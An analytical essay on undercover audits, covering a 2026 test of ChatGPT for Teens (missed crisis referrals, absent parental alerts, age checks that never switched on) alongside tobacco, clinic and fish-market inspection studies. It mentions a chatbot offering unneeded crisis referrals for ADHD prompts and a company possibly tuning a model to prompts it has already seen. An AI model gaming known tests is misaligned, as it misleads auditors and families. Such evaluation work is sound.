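On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the most thorough undercover test of the three. The institute is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Its testers had spent weeks using ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch, and afterward they repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total.

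Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, and picked 201. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
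| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute had set a pass mark of 95% for the most severe harms. Replies about suicide and self-harm included some resource 88% of the time both before and after the launch, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. For depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

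A missed referral is a different failure from harmful help. ChatGPT generally refused to provide self-harm methods or starvation diets, and the institute's clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. The 2025 test used different prompts and definitions of failure, so comparing its seemingly far worse result with this one doesn't show how much ChatGPT improved.

Of the three tests, only the institute's also checked for unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists had judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them (90%), a higher rate than for the prompts that did need one (74%). Some of the 27 may have been reasonable, since advice to see a doctor counts as a resource. A test that only counted referrals would have scored all 27 as successes.

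It is less clear that the new teen protections caused the changes. The institute says OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. The three-point fall in replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts, which ordinary variation between replies might explain. Such variation is less likely to explain the ten-point fall in replies with hotlines.

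#### Missing alerts to parents

OpenAI offers to notify parents who have linked their account to their child's when it detects signs of serious danger. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. In every conversation they explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

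Before publication, OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links the accounts, and it later added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that. ABC News reports in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that OpenAI then said most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate". The institute stood by its interpretation because other accounts had been linked for longer. Writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says the failures continued "well beyond that window".

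Both sides have a point. OpenAI had not published the three-hour delay, and a parent who links accounts at dinner and expects protection that evening would want to know about it. But accounts tested during the delay can't show whether alerts work once they are active, and the institute doesn't say how many accounts it tested outside the delay. If there were only five, a system that sent alerts in 45% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of sending none. Two of the four invented teenagers also had eating disorders, and OpenAI didn't switch on alerts for eating disorders until 10 September.

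The delay also makes the institute's explanation less certain. Across its wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history. But those accounts had also existed long enough for the link to become active. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a day and then starting the conversation.

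#### Adult accounts used by teenagers

The institute tested OpenAI's age prediction by sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged that age.

This shows that the age check can miss an obvious case for at least a week, but the test can't establish what share of real teenagers it misses, because the 1,000 prompts came from only a handful of accounts. OpenAI says its age estimate uses how old the account is and what times of day it is active. Adults sending about 140 prompts a day from new accounts may not resemble teenagers in those respects, even if their prompts are convincing.

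### What the failure rates can support

None of these tests can measure a test gap, because none has a block rate from the company for the same behaviour to compare with its own results. The institute complains that OpenAI has published no safety data for the individual teen features. X gave Brazil no technical evidence that its measures worked.

The wording of a claim can also make it hard to test. OpenAI promised alerts "in limited high-risk situations" and break reminders that "may" appear, so missing alerts or reminders would not strictly contradict those promises. The institute found that teenagers could easily leave Study mode, which is meant to tutor them instead of doing their homework, during hours a parent had set for it. But OpenAI's help pages had promised only that new chats would start in that mode. In such cases, an undercover test can show families how the product behaves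 but may not show that the company broke a promise.

A failure rate would apply to customers only if the test prompts also resembled their requests. All the testers tried to write realistic prompts, but none drew them at random from real conversations, which only the companies hold. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), an earlier test of several chatbots, found that they usually gave suitable replies to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges but did much worse in long conversations. A failure rate from single prompts, like the 53% from the API, could therefore be too low for a teenager who talks to ChatGPT for an hour. It could also be too high for teenagers in general, because most of their questions are presumably nothing like the 60 on the list.

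Repeating these tests will get harder to interpret, because OpenAI could tune ChatGPT to prompts it has already seen. The Center for Countering Digital Hate switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations, but then published all 60 of its prompts. The institute left most settings at their defaults, which allow training, and sent the same prompts before and after the launch. Referrals fell the second time, so there is no sign that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to those prompts. If referrals had risen, the institute would have needed new prompts to find out whether teenagers were any safer.

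## What do realistic mystery shoppers find that scripted checks miss?

An unannounced test can still miss most failures if the tester behaves differently from real customers. The clearest evidence comes from American teenagers sent to buy cigarettes and from actors who visited clinics in India and China. Teenagers who acted like ordinary young smokers, or whom the clerk already knew, bought cigarettes much more often than those following the official script. But some changes that sounded realistic had no effect, and one made clerks much stricter.

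### The standard tobacco check

The Synar Amendment, a 1992 US law, requires each state to keep the share of shops that sell tobacco to underage buyers at or below about 20%. A state that fails can lose up to 10% of a federal grant for preventing and treating addiction, according to SAMHSA's *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*. Each state measures its rate by sending a young buyer unannounced into each shop in a random sample.

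*May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research on these checks. The standard buyer is a plainly dressed non-smoker the clerk has never met. The buyer asks for a pack of cigarettes, gives their true age if asked, shows no ID and leaves quietly if the clerk refuses.

Lee and colleagues think criminal law explains much of this script. State laws generally make the sale a crime, and officials seem to have worried that a more persuasive buyer would let the shop plead entrapment. An obviously young buyer may also help in court, where some judges consider the offence unimportant. A fixed script also makes it easier to compare rates from year to year.

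### Young smokers, familiar faces and real identity cards

DiFranza, Savageau and Bouchard (2001), in *Is the standard compliance check protocol a valid measure*, compared the standard script with what young smokers really do in eight Massachusetts communities where official inspections had found that at least 90% of shops obeyed the law. Two teenagers of the same age, sex and ethnicity visited each of 160 shops on the same day, at least half an hour apart. One, a non-smoker, followed the script. The other, a smoker, dressed as usual and could lie, chat or show a real identity card.

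The non-smokers bought cigarettes in 11 shops (7%), about what the official inspections would predict. The smokers bought them in 28 (17.5%).

In the published result, smokers had 5.7 times the odds of a sale, where the odds are sales divided by refusals. The raw counts give a ratio of about 2.9. The higher figure comes from a model that adjusts for the clerk's apparent age, the community and whether the clerk asked for identification. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from 1.5 to 22, so the study is good evidence that natural behaviour raised sales, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

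Even these smokers were strangers to the clerks. In *Validity of Assessments of Youth Access to Tobacco* (Landrine and Klonoff, 2003), young smokers reported buying cigarettes at shops where they were regulars, so the researchers had non-smoking teenagers become regulars too. Each bought small items such as soda or sweets from the same clerk four times in about a week, then asked for cigarettes on the fifth visit.

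Teenagers familiar to the clerks had 5.5 times the odds of a sale that strangers had. Among 17-year-olds, clerks sold to 62.5% of the familiar teenagers and 6% of the strangers. That is an odds ratio of about 26, so familiarity presumably helped the 15- and 16-year-olds much less. The researchers ran standard checks before and after the familiar teenagers' visits, so it is unlikely that the shops had just become more lenient.

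Official surveys leave out familiar buyers by design. The federal form in the State of Maine's *Annual Synar Report* lists "inspector knows salesperson" as a reason for not completing a check. Maine left four of more than a thousand checks uncompleted for that reason in the year to September 2025. That hardly affects the result, but Maine's 7.7% violation rate covers only sales to strangers.

The standard script can also end the test too early. Levinson, Hendershott and Byers ran 1,083 purchase attempts in Colorado, in a study included in Lee and colleagues' review. Clerks asked for identification 87% of the time. They sold in 1.9% of cases when the buyer claimed not to have any, and in 12.2% when the buyer handed over a real ID showing the holder was under 21.

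Showing the card made a sale about six times as likely, even though the card proved that the sale was illegal. Landrine, who found a similar effect in California, wrote that clerks often ask for a card but fail to work out the customer's age from it, according to Convenience Store News' *Clerks Fooled by Teen Smokers*. A buyer without a card can't expose this weakness.

### Changes that did nothing or backfired

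Lee and colleagues' review includes several other experiments on the buyer's behaviour. The table gives the odds of a sale relative to the standard script, so a figure below 1 means fewer sales.

| What the buyer did | Odds of a sale, relative to the standard script | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved as a young smoker normally would | 5.7 | 1.5 to 22 |
| Became a regular customer first | 5.5 | 2.9 to 10.4 |
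| Claimed to be 18 and insisted on it | 4.2 | 1.7 to 10.6 |
| Flashed a real identity card unasked | 3.8 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
| Put snacks on the counter first | 0.88 | 0.35 to 2.2 |
| Showed a note from their father | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.32 |

The results for insisting, snacks and the note all come from *Predicting youth access to tobacco* (Klonoff and Landrine, 2004), in which 21 teenagers visited 232 California shops. The teenagers with a note said the cigarettes were for their father, and clerks typically laughed at the note. An inspector who assumed that teenagers buy cigarettes this way, and tested only with the note, would have concluded that the shops were far stricter than they were.

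The snack result is harder to interpret because its odds ratio of 0.88 adjusts for whether the clerk asked for identification. Asking was the strongest predictor of a refusal, and, excluding visits with a note, clerks asked least often when the teenager was also buying snacks. If snacks work by distracting the clerk from asking, the adjustment removes the effect the researchers were looking for.

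Schmidt avoided this problem in Baltimore by directly comparing sales with crisps, with a newspaper and with no extra item, and found no difference in 237 checks. Levinson and Patnaik later linked snacks to 2.5 times the odds of a sale, but their buyers chose whether to buy one, and more confident buyers may have done so more often.

The evidence on lying about age is mixed too. Insisting on being 18 helped in California. In New York State, Hyland, Cummings and Seiwell found no difference when a 15-year-old girl claimed to be 18 if asked, but she made only 76 attempts, too few to detect a modest effect.

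The Massachusetts smokers got cigarettes in 19 of 23 attempts when they didn't lie and in 9 of 137 when they did. They had no need to lie unless the clerk challenged them, so the lies mostly happened in shops that were already being careful, and the difference doesn't show that lying hurt their chances. To measure the effect of lying, researchers have to decide at random, before the visit, which buyers will lie.

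Lee and colleagues conclude that protocols imitating real teenagers were "consistently associated" with more sales, but their table supports a slightly weaker claim. Natural behaviour as a whole and familiarity each had a large effect, but only one experiment tested each, and individual tricks ranged from helpful to counterproductive. Most of the experiments are also more than twenty years old. The legal age has since risen to 21, and FDA's *The 5 Ws of Undercover Buy Compliance Check Inspections* tells shops to check the photo identification of anyone under 30, so the effect sizes may have changed.

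### The buyer's skill

Two buyers can follow the same script and get very different results. In Worcester, Massachusetts, DiFranza, Coleman and St. Cyr sent three 15-year-old boys to buy tobacco. All three were non-smokers, showed no identification and told the truth about their age. Their success rates ranged from 26.5% to 88.4%. If the least successful boy had inspected one town and the most successful another, the second town would have appeared to have more than three times the violation rate, even if its shops were no worse.

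The boys also did better as they gained practice, succeeding in 45.5% of the first third of their attempts, 53.6% of the middle third and 60.4% of the last. Nobody randomly assigned the amount of practice, so part of the rise could have another cause, such as a change in the shops. Still, an inspector who saw the same rise between two surveys would probably blame the shops, even if the buyers had only become more skilled.

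Age matters as well. Lee and colleagues cite a Massachusetts study from 1996 and 1997 in which 13-year-olds succeeded 4.2% of the time and 16-year-olds 30.5%. Maine's latest figures show that the choice of buyer still makes a difference:

| Maine buyers, year to September 2025 | Attempts | Sales | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, both sexes | 258 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Men aged 18 | 555 | 34 | 6.1% |
| Women aged 19 | 168 | 19 | 11.3% |
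| Women aged 20 | 130 | 22 | 16.9% |
| All buyers | 1,172 | 89 | 7.6% |

Men aged 18 made almost half the attempts. If every buyer had succeeded as often as the 20-year-old women, the state's rate would have been more than twice as high, and much closer to the 20% limit. But Maine used only 11 buyers, so the women's rate may reflect the skill of one or two people as much as their age.

### What practitioners say and what they do

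Health researchers use a kind of mystery shopper called a standardised patient, an actor trained to present the same case at every clinic. In an announced interview, they can also ask the same practitioners what they would do for a hypothetical patient. The difference between what practitioners say they would do and what they do for the actor is called the know-do gap.

Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, studied 340 practitioners in Bihar, a poor, largely rural Indian state. In interviews about a child with diarrhoea, 20.9% proposed a potentially harmful treatment, but 71.9% offered one when actors came in unannounced.

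The gap almost disappears if we measure only whether practitioners offered the correct treatment, which is oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture of sugar and salts dissolved in water. Only 3.5% of practitioners offered it in the interview, and Mohanan and colleagues found that none offered it to the actors. This is another floor effect, and an evaluator who counted only correct treatments would have thought the interview predicted practice rather well.

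Studies of tuberculosis care in Delhi and China show the gap more cleanly because they tested the same practitioners twice on the same scripted case. Researchers first sent an actor to present the case and, some weeks later, asked about it as a hypothetical in an interview. Practitioners were much more likely to choose appropriate care in the interview. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, use of chest X-rays or sputum tests was higher in the interviews by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

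The cases were identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain these gaps, as they might in most comparisons of known and fresh items. But the interview differs from the visit in other ways. For example, a practitioner who recommends an X-ray in an interview doesn't have to persuade a patient to pay for it.

The gap is sometimes smaller. For diabetes in rural China, *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports that practitioners covered 42% of the essential questions and examinations in interviews and 27% with actors. Because the gap can vary between illnesses, researchers can't correct every interview score by subtracting a standard amount.

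For *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns to find out why practitioners who know about rehydration salts rarely prescribe them. The researchers randomly varied whether an actor, posing as the parent of a sick two-year-old, asked for the salts, asked for antibiotics or expressed no preference. Some actors with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, which removed the provider's profit from selling a more expensive drug. In half the towns, the researchers also gave every provider a six-week supply of the salts.

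Providers gave or prescribed the salts to 28% of actors who expressed no preference and to 55% of those who asked for them. On average, providers thought only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, but in household surveys patients preferred them more often than any other treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misperception explains 42% of the under-prescribing, compared with 6% for being out of stock and 5% for the profit motive, which leaves almost half unexplained.

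The trial also shows how much a single sentence in an actor's script can matter. The rate at which Indian providers give the salts to real patients depends partly on how many patients ask for them, so neither 28% nor 55% is the general rate.

### Measuring realism

A script is realistic if customers really behave that way, and a researcher can check whether they do. Suppose customers approach a business in several different ways. If $w_k$ is the share of requests made in way $k$, and $F_k$ is the failure rate for those requests, then the failure rate for customers overall is

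$$F = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

In Landrine and Klonoff's experiment, clerks sold cigarettes to 17-year-olds 62.5% of the time if the teenagers were regular customers and 6% of the time if they were strangers. The standard check, which uses strangers, gives 6% regardless of how many attempts by 17-year-olds are at shops where they are regulars. If half are, the overall sales rate is about 34%. If nine in ten are, it is about 57%.

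An experiment with randomly assigned scripts can measure the failure rate for each script, but the share of customers who behave as each script does has to be estimated from evidence about customers. Landrine and Klonoff asked young smokers how they bought cigarettes, and Wagner and colleagues used household surveys to learn which treatment patients wanted. Without such evidence, a tester can report a rate for each script but has no good way to combine them into an overall rate.

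Calling whichever script produces the most failures the realistic one would also be a mistake, because the auditor would be choosing the test to make the product look bad. The teenager who insists on being 18 got many more cigarettes than the standard buyer, but this doesn't show how many teenagers insist.

### What carries over to AI products

A chatbot that can draw on a user's earlier conversations may treat that user differently from someone with a new account. In shops, the safeguard was weaker for familiar teenagers, but a chatbot's safeguard could be weaker or stronger for returning users. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it rates as higher risk. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the only four alerts to parents came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Testing only new accounts could therefore make a safeguard look weaker than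 it is for long-standing users. An auditor would have to test both kinds of account to find out whether the safeguard treats them differently.

Giving a chatbot a plausible purpose resembles showing a shopkeeper the father's note or the identity card, and those two had opposite effects. The chatbot and shop tests also differ in what counts as a failure. Selling cigarettes to a 15-year-old is illegal whatever reason the buyer gives, so a shop inspector can count any such sale as a failure. But a nurse who asks a chatbot about overdoses should often get an answer. If a chatbot refuses a question but answers once the user explains why they are asking, the auditor has to decide whether the answer was wrong before counting it as a failure.

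A long conversation is a bit like the four friendly visits the teenagers made before asking for cigarettes. Common Sense Media's earlier finding that chatbots handled mental-health prompts much worse in long conversations than in brief ones is consistent with this. But the teenagers could save their scripted request for the last visit, while each message in a long conversation depends on the reply before it, so two testers who start with the same message may soon be having different conversations. The tester's skill probably matters even more here than it did for the three boys in Worcester, so an auditor who compares two products should have the same testers try both.

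A text chat doesn't show what the tester looks like, so an adult can pose as a 15-year-old, which wouldn't work at a shop counter. But the tester has to imitate whatever the age check uses instead of appearance, such as the times of day when a teenager is active.

Ending a test before the sale is complete is another shortcut that may not carry over to chatbots. In Erie County, New York, Cummings and colleagues had a 16-year-old try to buy cigarettes and either pay or claim at the till to be short of money. Clerks were willing to sell at similar rates, 61% when he paid and 68% when he didn't, so inspectors could count a sale without completing it. A chatbot may begin a reply as if it will help and then provide nothing harmful, so a grader needs to see the whole reply.

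AI auditors have one advantage over the tobacco researchers, who could not guarantee that both teenagers would meet the same clerk. An auditor can send the same product two requests within seconds, from two similar accounts, that differ only in the feature under study. The auditor could also copy the tuberculosis studies and use identical conversations in an unannounced audit and an announced test. The unannounced audit should come first, as the actors' visits did, because the announced test would show the company the conversations.

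## How do the timing and frequency of inspections change behaviour?

The timing and number of inspections can change both how a business behaves and how much of its behaviour an inspector sees. In an experiment in Chilean fish markets, unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than regularly scheduled visits did, but many of the vendors who kept selling illegally learned to hide it. A trial in Danish hospitals, where the results had no consequences, found no detectable difference between surprise and announced visits. Research on alcohol sales suggests that the effect of a single visit can wear off within months.

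### Illegal fish in Chilean markets

Every September, Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, while the fish reproduce. The boats work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, enforced the ban at the street markets where most customers buy hake. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with Sernapesca to run the September 2015 inspections as an experiment, which they describe in *Slippery Fish*.

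Vendors in these markets work in groups called circuits. Each circuit moves between several markets, setting up in each on the same days every week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of the study's 106 circuits for inspections. On each visit, two officials searched every fish stall. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers also randomly varied the inspection schedule. Some circuits were due visits at the same time on the same day each week, while for others the day kept changing. Separately, some circuits were due one visit a week and others two. The inspectors followed the schedule without knowing it was part of an experiment. In some areas, Sernapesca also ran an information campaign, with letters, flyers and posters asking customers to respect the ban.

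To measure the results, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most were women in their forties, like the markets' typical customers. In about 900 visits to stalls, they asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers didn't know which circuits were due for inspection. The researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had offered hake, so vendors ran no risk of a fine from these visits and had nothing to learn from them.

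Sernapesca's own records would have made illegal sales look much less common. Its inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they searched, while the shoppers could buy it at 26% of the stalls they visited, although the shoppers also went to circuits that were not due any inspections.

The share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points that September even in the comparison circuits, which had neither inspections nor a campaign. The table shows how much further it fell under each inspection schedule.

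| Schedule | Circuits | Average visits made | Additional fall in stalls selling hake (points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 44 | 2.7 | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable | 39 | 2.4 | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| Once a week | 49 | 1.4 | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | 34 | 4.1 | 7.0 | $17.79 |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is 13.2 points (p = 0.036), which implies a 95% interval from about 1 to 26 points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that unpredictability helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

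The result for frequency is much weaker. Weekly visits did better than twice-weekly ones by 9.2 points, but the p-value is 0.28 and the implied interval runs from about −7 to 26 points, so twice-weekly visits could have been somewhat better. VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), a summary of a talk by Mobarak, presents greater compliance under less frequent visits as a finding, but these data are too imprecise to support that. The cost figures have the same weakness because they depend on the same estimates.

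Sernapesca also visited only 69% of the circuits scheduled for inspections, and it visited 22% of the others at least once by mistake. The estimates therefore describe the effect of scheduling inspections, and carrying them all out might have had a larger effect.

### Hiding the fish

The shoppers saw two common defensive actions, or ways vendors tried to avoid being caught while still breaking the ban. Some vendors hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, before the ban began. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it.

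Much of the "frozen" fish was evidently fresh. Many vendors told the shoppers so, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" fish. Vendors also had little reason to freeze fish at other times. Six months later, the shoppers found no stalls hiding fish.

In circuits with inspections but no information campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in the comparison circuits. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the difference was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. A regulator that checked only the displays would have overestimated the effect of its inspections.

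The direct observations of hiding are stronger evidence than the gap between those two estimates. In circuits due for inspection, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold it hidden. In uninspected circuits, about 4% of vendors did one or the other when an inspected circuit was within 10 kilometres, and none did when the nearest was farther away. This suggests that news of the inspections had spread.

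Vendors used these tactics more as they gained experience. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits were hiding it or calling it frozen. After a fourth visit, almost all the remaining sellers were doing so. The share rose partly because some vendors who had sold hake openly stopped selling it. But the share of all vendors who hid their hake or called it frozen also rose over the month.

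When inspectors kept to one market, vendors could also obey the ban there and sell hake at the circuit's other markets. In the second half of the month, the same vendors were more likely to offer hake on days and in places where they hadn't met an inspector. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for convenience. Still, it offers a simple explanation for the predictable schedule's poor results.

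Where Sernapesca ran only the information campaign, the share of stalls selling any hake fell by an additional 13.1 percentage points, about as much as under inspections. Nobody hid or "froze" fish, since vendors had no reason to hide it from customers. The government expanded the campaign the following year.

### Why more visits can backfire

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model of what vendors learn from each visit. Vendors learn that inspections are more likely than they had thought, which discourages selling. But they also see how inspectors search, which makes fines easier to avoid.

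In the model, a vendor gains $v$ from selling hake on a given day and pays a fine $\Omega$ if caught. The vendor believes that an inspector will come with probability $\hat\theta$. Hiding the fish costs $c$ and gives the vendor a chance $g$ of escaping the fine during an inspection. The expected gains are

$$\text{selling openly: } v - \Omega\hat\theta$$

$$\text{selling hidden fish: } v - c - \Omega\hat\theta(1-g)$$

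A vendor who doesn't sell gains nothing, so it is worth selling whenever either expression is above zero.

Take a benefit of 1, a fine of 18 and a hiding cost of 0.1. A new vendor who has no idea how to fool an inspector can only sell openly, which is worthwhile if the chance of an inspection is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. Now suppose the vendor has learned to escape the fine 70% of the time. Selling hidden fish is worthwhile as long as the chance of an inspection is below

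$$\frac{v-c}{\Omega(1-g)} = \frac{0.9}{18 \times 0.3} \approx 16.7\%$$

The experienced vendor therefore tolerates three times as much inspection as the new one. If both expect an inspection on 14% of days, the new vendor stops selling, while the experienced one hides the fish and keeps selling.

Vendors' expectations also change with experience. In one of the model's simulations, vendors start out expecting an inspection on 5% of days, as if they had already seen 2 inspections in 40 days. If 5 inspections follow in the next 10 days, their estimate rises to 14% (7 in 50). If only 3 follow, it rises to 10%. More frequent inspections therefore frighten vendors sooner, but they also teach vendors to hide sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly vendors learn to hide.

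In the model, the advantage of infrequent visits is temporary. As vendors learn to hide their fish, their chance of escaping a fine levels off at 70% in this example, and their estimate of the inspection rate approaches the true rate. Once they have little left to learn, more visits only make selling riskier. In the long run, vendors inspected on 10% of days keep selling hidden fish, while those inspected on 20% of days stop.

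In the simulation, frequent visits do worse only from about the 12th to the 24th of 30 periods. The experiment lasted one month, so it couldn't show whether real vendors would follow the same pattern. The model also assumes that inspectors never improve. If inspectors had started checking the coolers and fining people for "frozen" fish, much of what vendors had learned would have stopped working.

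### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

Surprise made little or no difference in the closest thing to a direct test of announced against unannounced inspections. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues randomly divided 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals into two groups (*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, 2017). Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12.

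The inspectors, working in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, checked each hospital department they visited against 113 indicators of good practice. Hospitals inspected without notice met the standard in 96.0% of 8,519 checks, compared with 96.5% of 7,683 checks at hospitals given notice. The estimated difference was −0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.51 to 1.31).

That interval rules out the 5-point difference that the researchers designed the trial to detect, but not a smaller one that might still matter. If surprise inspections found 2.5 points more failures, for example, the failure rate would rise from 3.5% to 6.0%, an increase of about 70%.

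The trial's 16,202 checks also gave less information than the same number of independent checks would have, because results from the same hospital tend to be similar. Ehlers and colleagues had assumed a correlation of 0.01 between checks within a hospital, but it turned out to be 0.11. By the usual formula for grouped data, the checks gave about as much information as 200 independent ones. The assumed correlation would have made that figure about 2,000.

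A more important limitation is that the hospitals had little at stake. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed in advance that the results would stay unpublished and wouldn't affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. If they didn't prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals and would have found no difference, even if hospitals can make themselves look better when the results count. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that hospitals had agreed not to prepare, but couldn't confirm them.

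The hospitals were also already passing 96% of checks, so they had few failures to conceal by preparing. In Chile, by contrast, vendors stood to lose two weeks' earnings, many were breaking the rule, and they could hide the evidence in a cooler. An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more health organisations would fail to reach the accreditation threshold if inspectors gave only short notice.

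### How quickly the effect of a visit fades

The improvement in behaviour after an inspection can be temporary. *Preventing youth access to alcohol* (Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson, 2005) followed 942 shops, bars and restaurants in 20 cities in the American Midwest for four years. Every two weeks, researchers tried to buy alcohol there without showing identification. Meanwhile, state and local authorities ran their own enforcement checks.

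UF Health's *Police alcohol checks put sales to teens on ice*, a university news report on the study, says the researchers' buyers made 7,242 attempts to buy alcohol, and about a fifth succeeded. It also counts 959 enforcement checks. The researchers compared the dates to see how the likelihood of an illegal sale changed after a check. The table combines figures from both accounts.

| Time since the check | Reduction in likelihood of a sale, shops | Reduction, bars and restaurants |
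|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 17% | 17% |
| Two weeks | 11% | 14% |
| Two months | 3% | 11% |
| Three months | None | 8.2% |

Even the immediate effect was modest. A 17% reduction would take a shop from selling in 20 of every 100 attempts to selling in about 17.

In shops, the effect halved roughly every three and a half weeks. If each new check restored it in full, the average reduction would be about 6% with a check every three months and about 11% with a check every month. Tripling the number of checks would therefore increase deterrence substantially, but by less than a factor of two.

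The authorities chose when and where to make the enforcement checks, so the study's estimates are less reliable than those from a randomised trial. The checks mainly affected the premises that received them, with little spread to others nearby. In Chile, by contrast, vendors in some uninspected circuits started hiding fish too.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, draws on this study in its advice to local authorities. It recommends checking every seller frequently and unpredictably, and continuing the checks over time. It also recommends publicising the checks, so that sellers know they are happening but not when.

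Longer-term evidence from South Carolina favours frequent checks more than the Chilean experiment did. Newswise's *Statewide retail alcohol compliance checks cut drink driving crashes* reports that over 11 years, illegal alcohol sales in the state fell as checks increased, rose as checks declined, and later fell again. Other things may have changed over those years, so the pattern doesn't prove that the checks reduced sales.

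The kind of inspection might also explain why frequent inspections seemed to help in South Carolina but not in Chile. Chilean inspectors arrived openly and searched the stall, so a vendor could hide the fish from them and keep selling it to customers. In an alcohol check, the inspector sends an underage buyer into the store. A clerk who can't tell this buyer from other underage customers has to refuse them all, and getting better at hiding bottles doesn't help.

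### When it is better to announce

Surprise inspections are not always best, even in theory. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) shows why with a model in which $G$ police officers patrol $Z$ miles of road, and each officer can watch one mile. A driver gains $V$ from speeding on a mile and pays a fine $K$ if caught.

If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine on each mile is $KG/Z$. Drivers speed everywhere if this is less than $V$, and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce the positions, drivers slow down on exactly the $G$ miles with an officer, provided that $K$ is greater than $V$. Announcing is therefore better when

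$$\frac{KG}{Z} < V < K$$

Suppose there are 100 miles of road, each officer covers one mile, speeding is worth 20 per mile to a driver, and the fine is 100. With 10 officers in secret positions, the expected fine is 10 per mile, so everyone speeds. Announcing the positions would stop speeding on the 10 miles the officers cover. With 25 officers, the expected fine is 25 per mile, so secrecy stops speeding on all 100 miles, while announcing the positions would let drivers speed on 75 of them.

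Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. If learning takes so much effort that students would otherwise learn nothing, a teacher can do better by telling them what the exam will cover. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), gives the general rule that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired behaviour difficult.

The Chilean model supports a similar conclusion about where to send inspectors. In the worked example, an experienced vendor stops selling in a market only when the chance of an inspection there is above 16.7%. If an inspectorate has a total inspection probability of 20% to divide between two markets, giving each 10% would not stop sales in either, but giving all 20% to one would stop sales there. With a total of 40%, it could give each market 20% and stop sales in both. The long-run case for unpredictability therefore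 depends on having enough inspectors.

In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) give a simple example. Of 100 citizens, 50 would never commit a crime and 50 would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of not being checked, so all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If half of each group has brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else, the 25 brown-eyed potential offenders obey the law and the number of crimes falls from 50 to 25.

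Concentrating police on one group only works if people can't leave that group, as when it is defined by eye colour. The Chilean vendors could sell their hake at another market, so concentrating on one market often moved the sales elsewhere.

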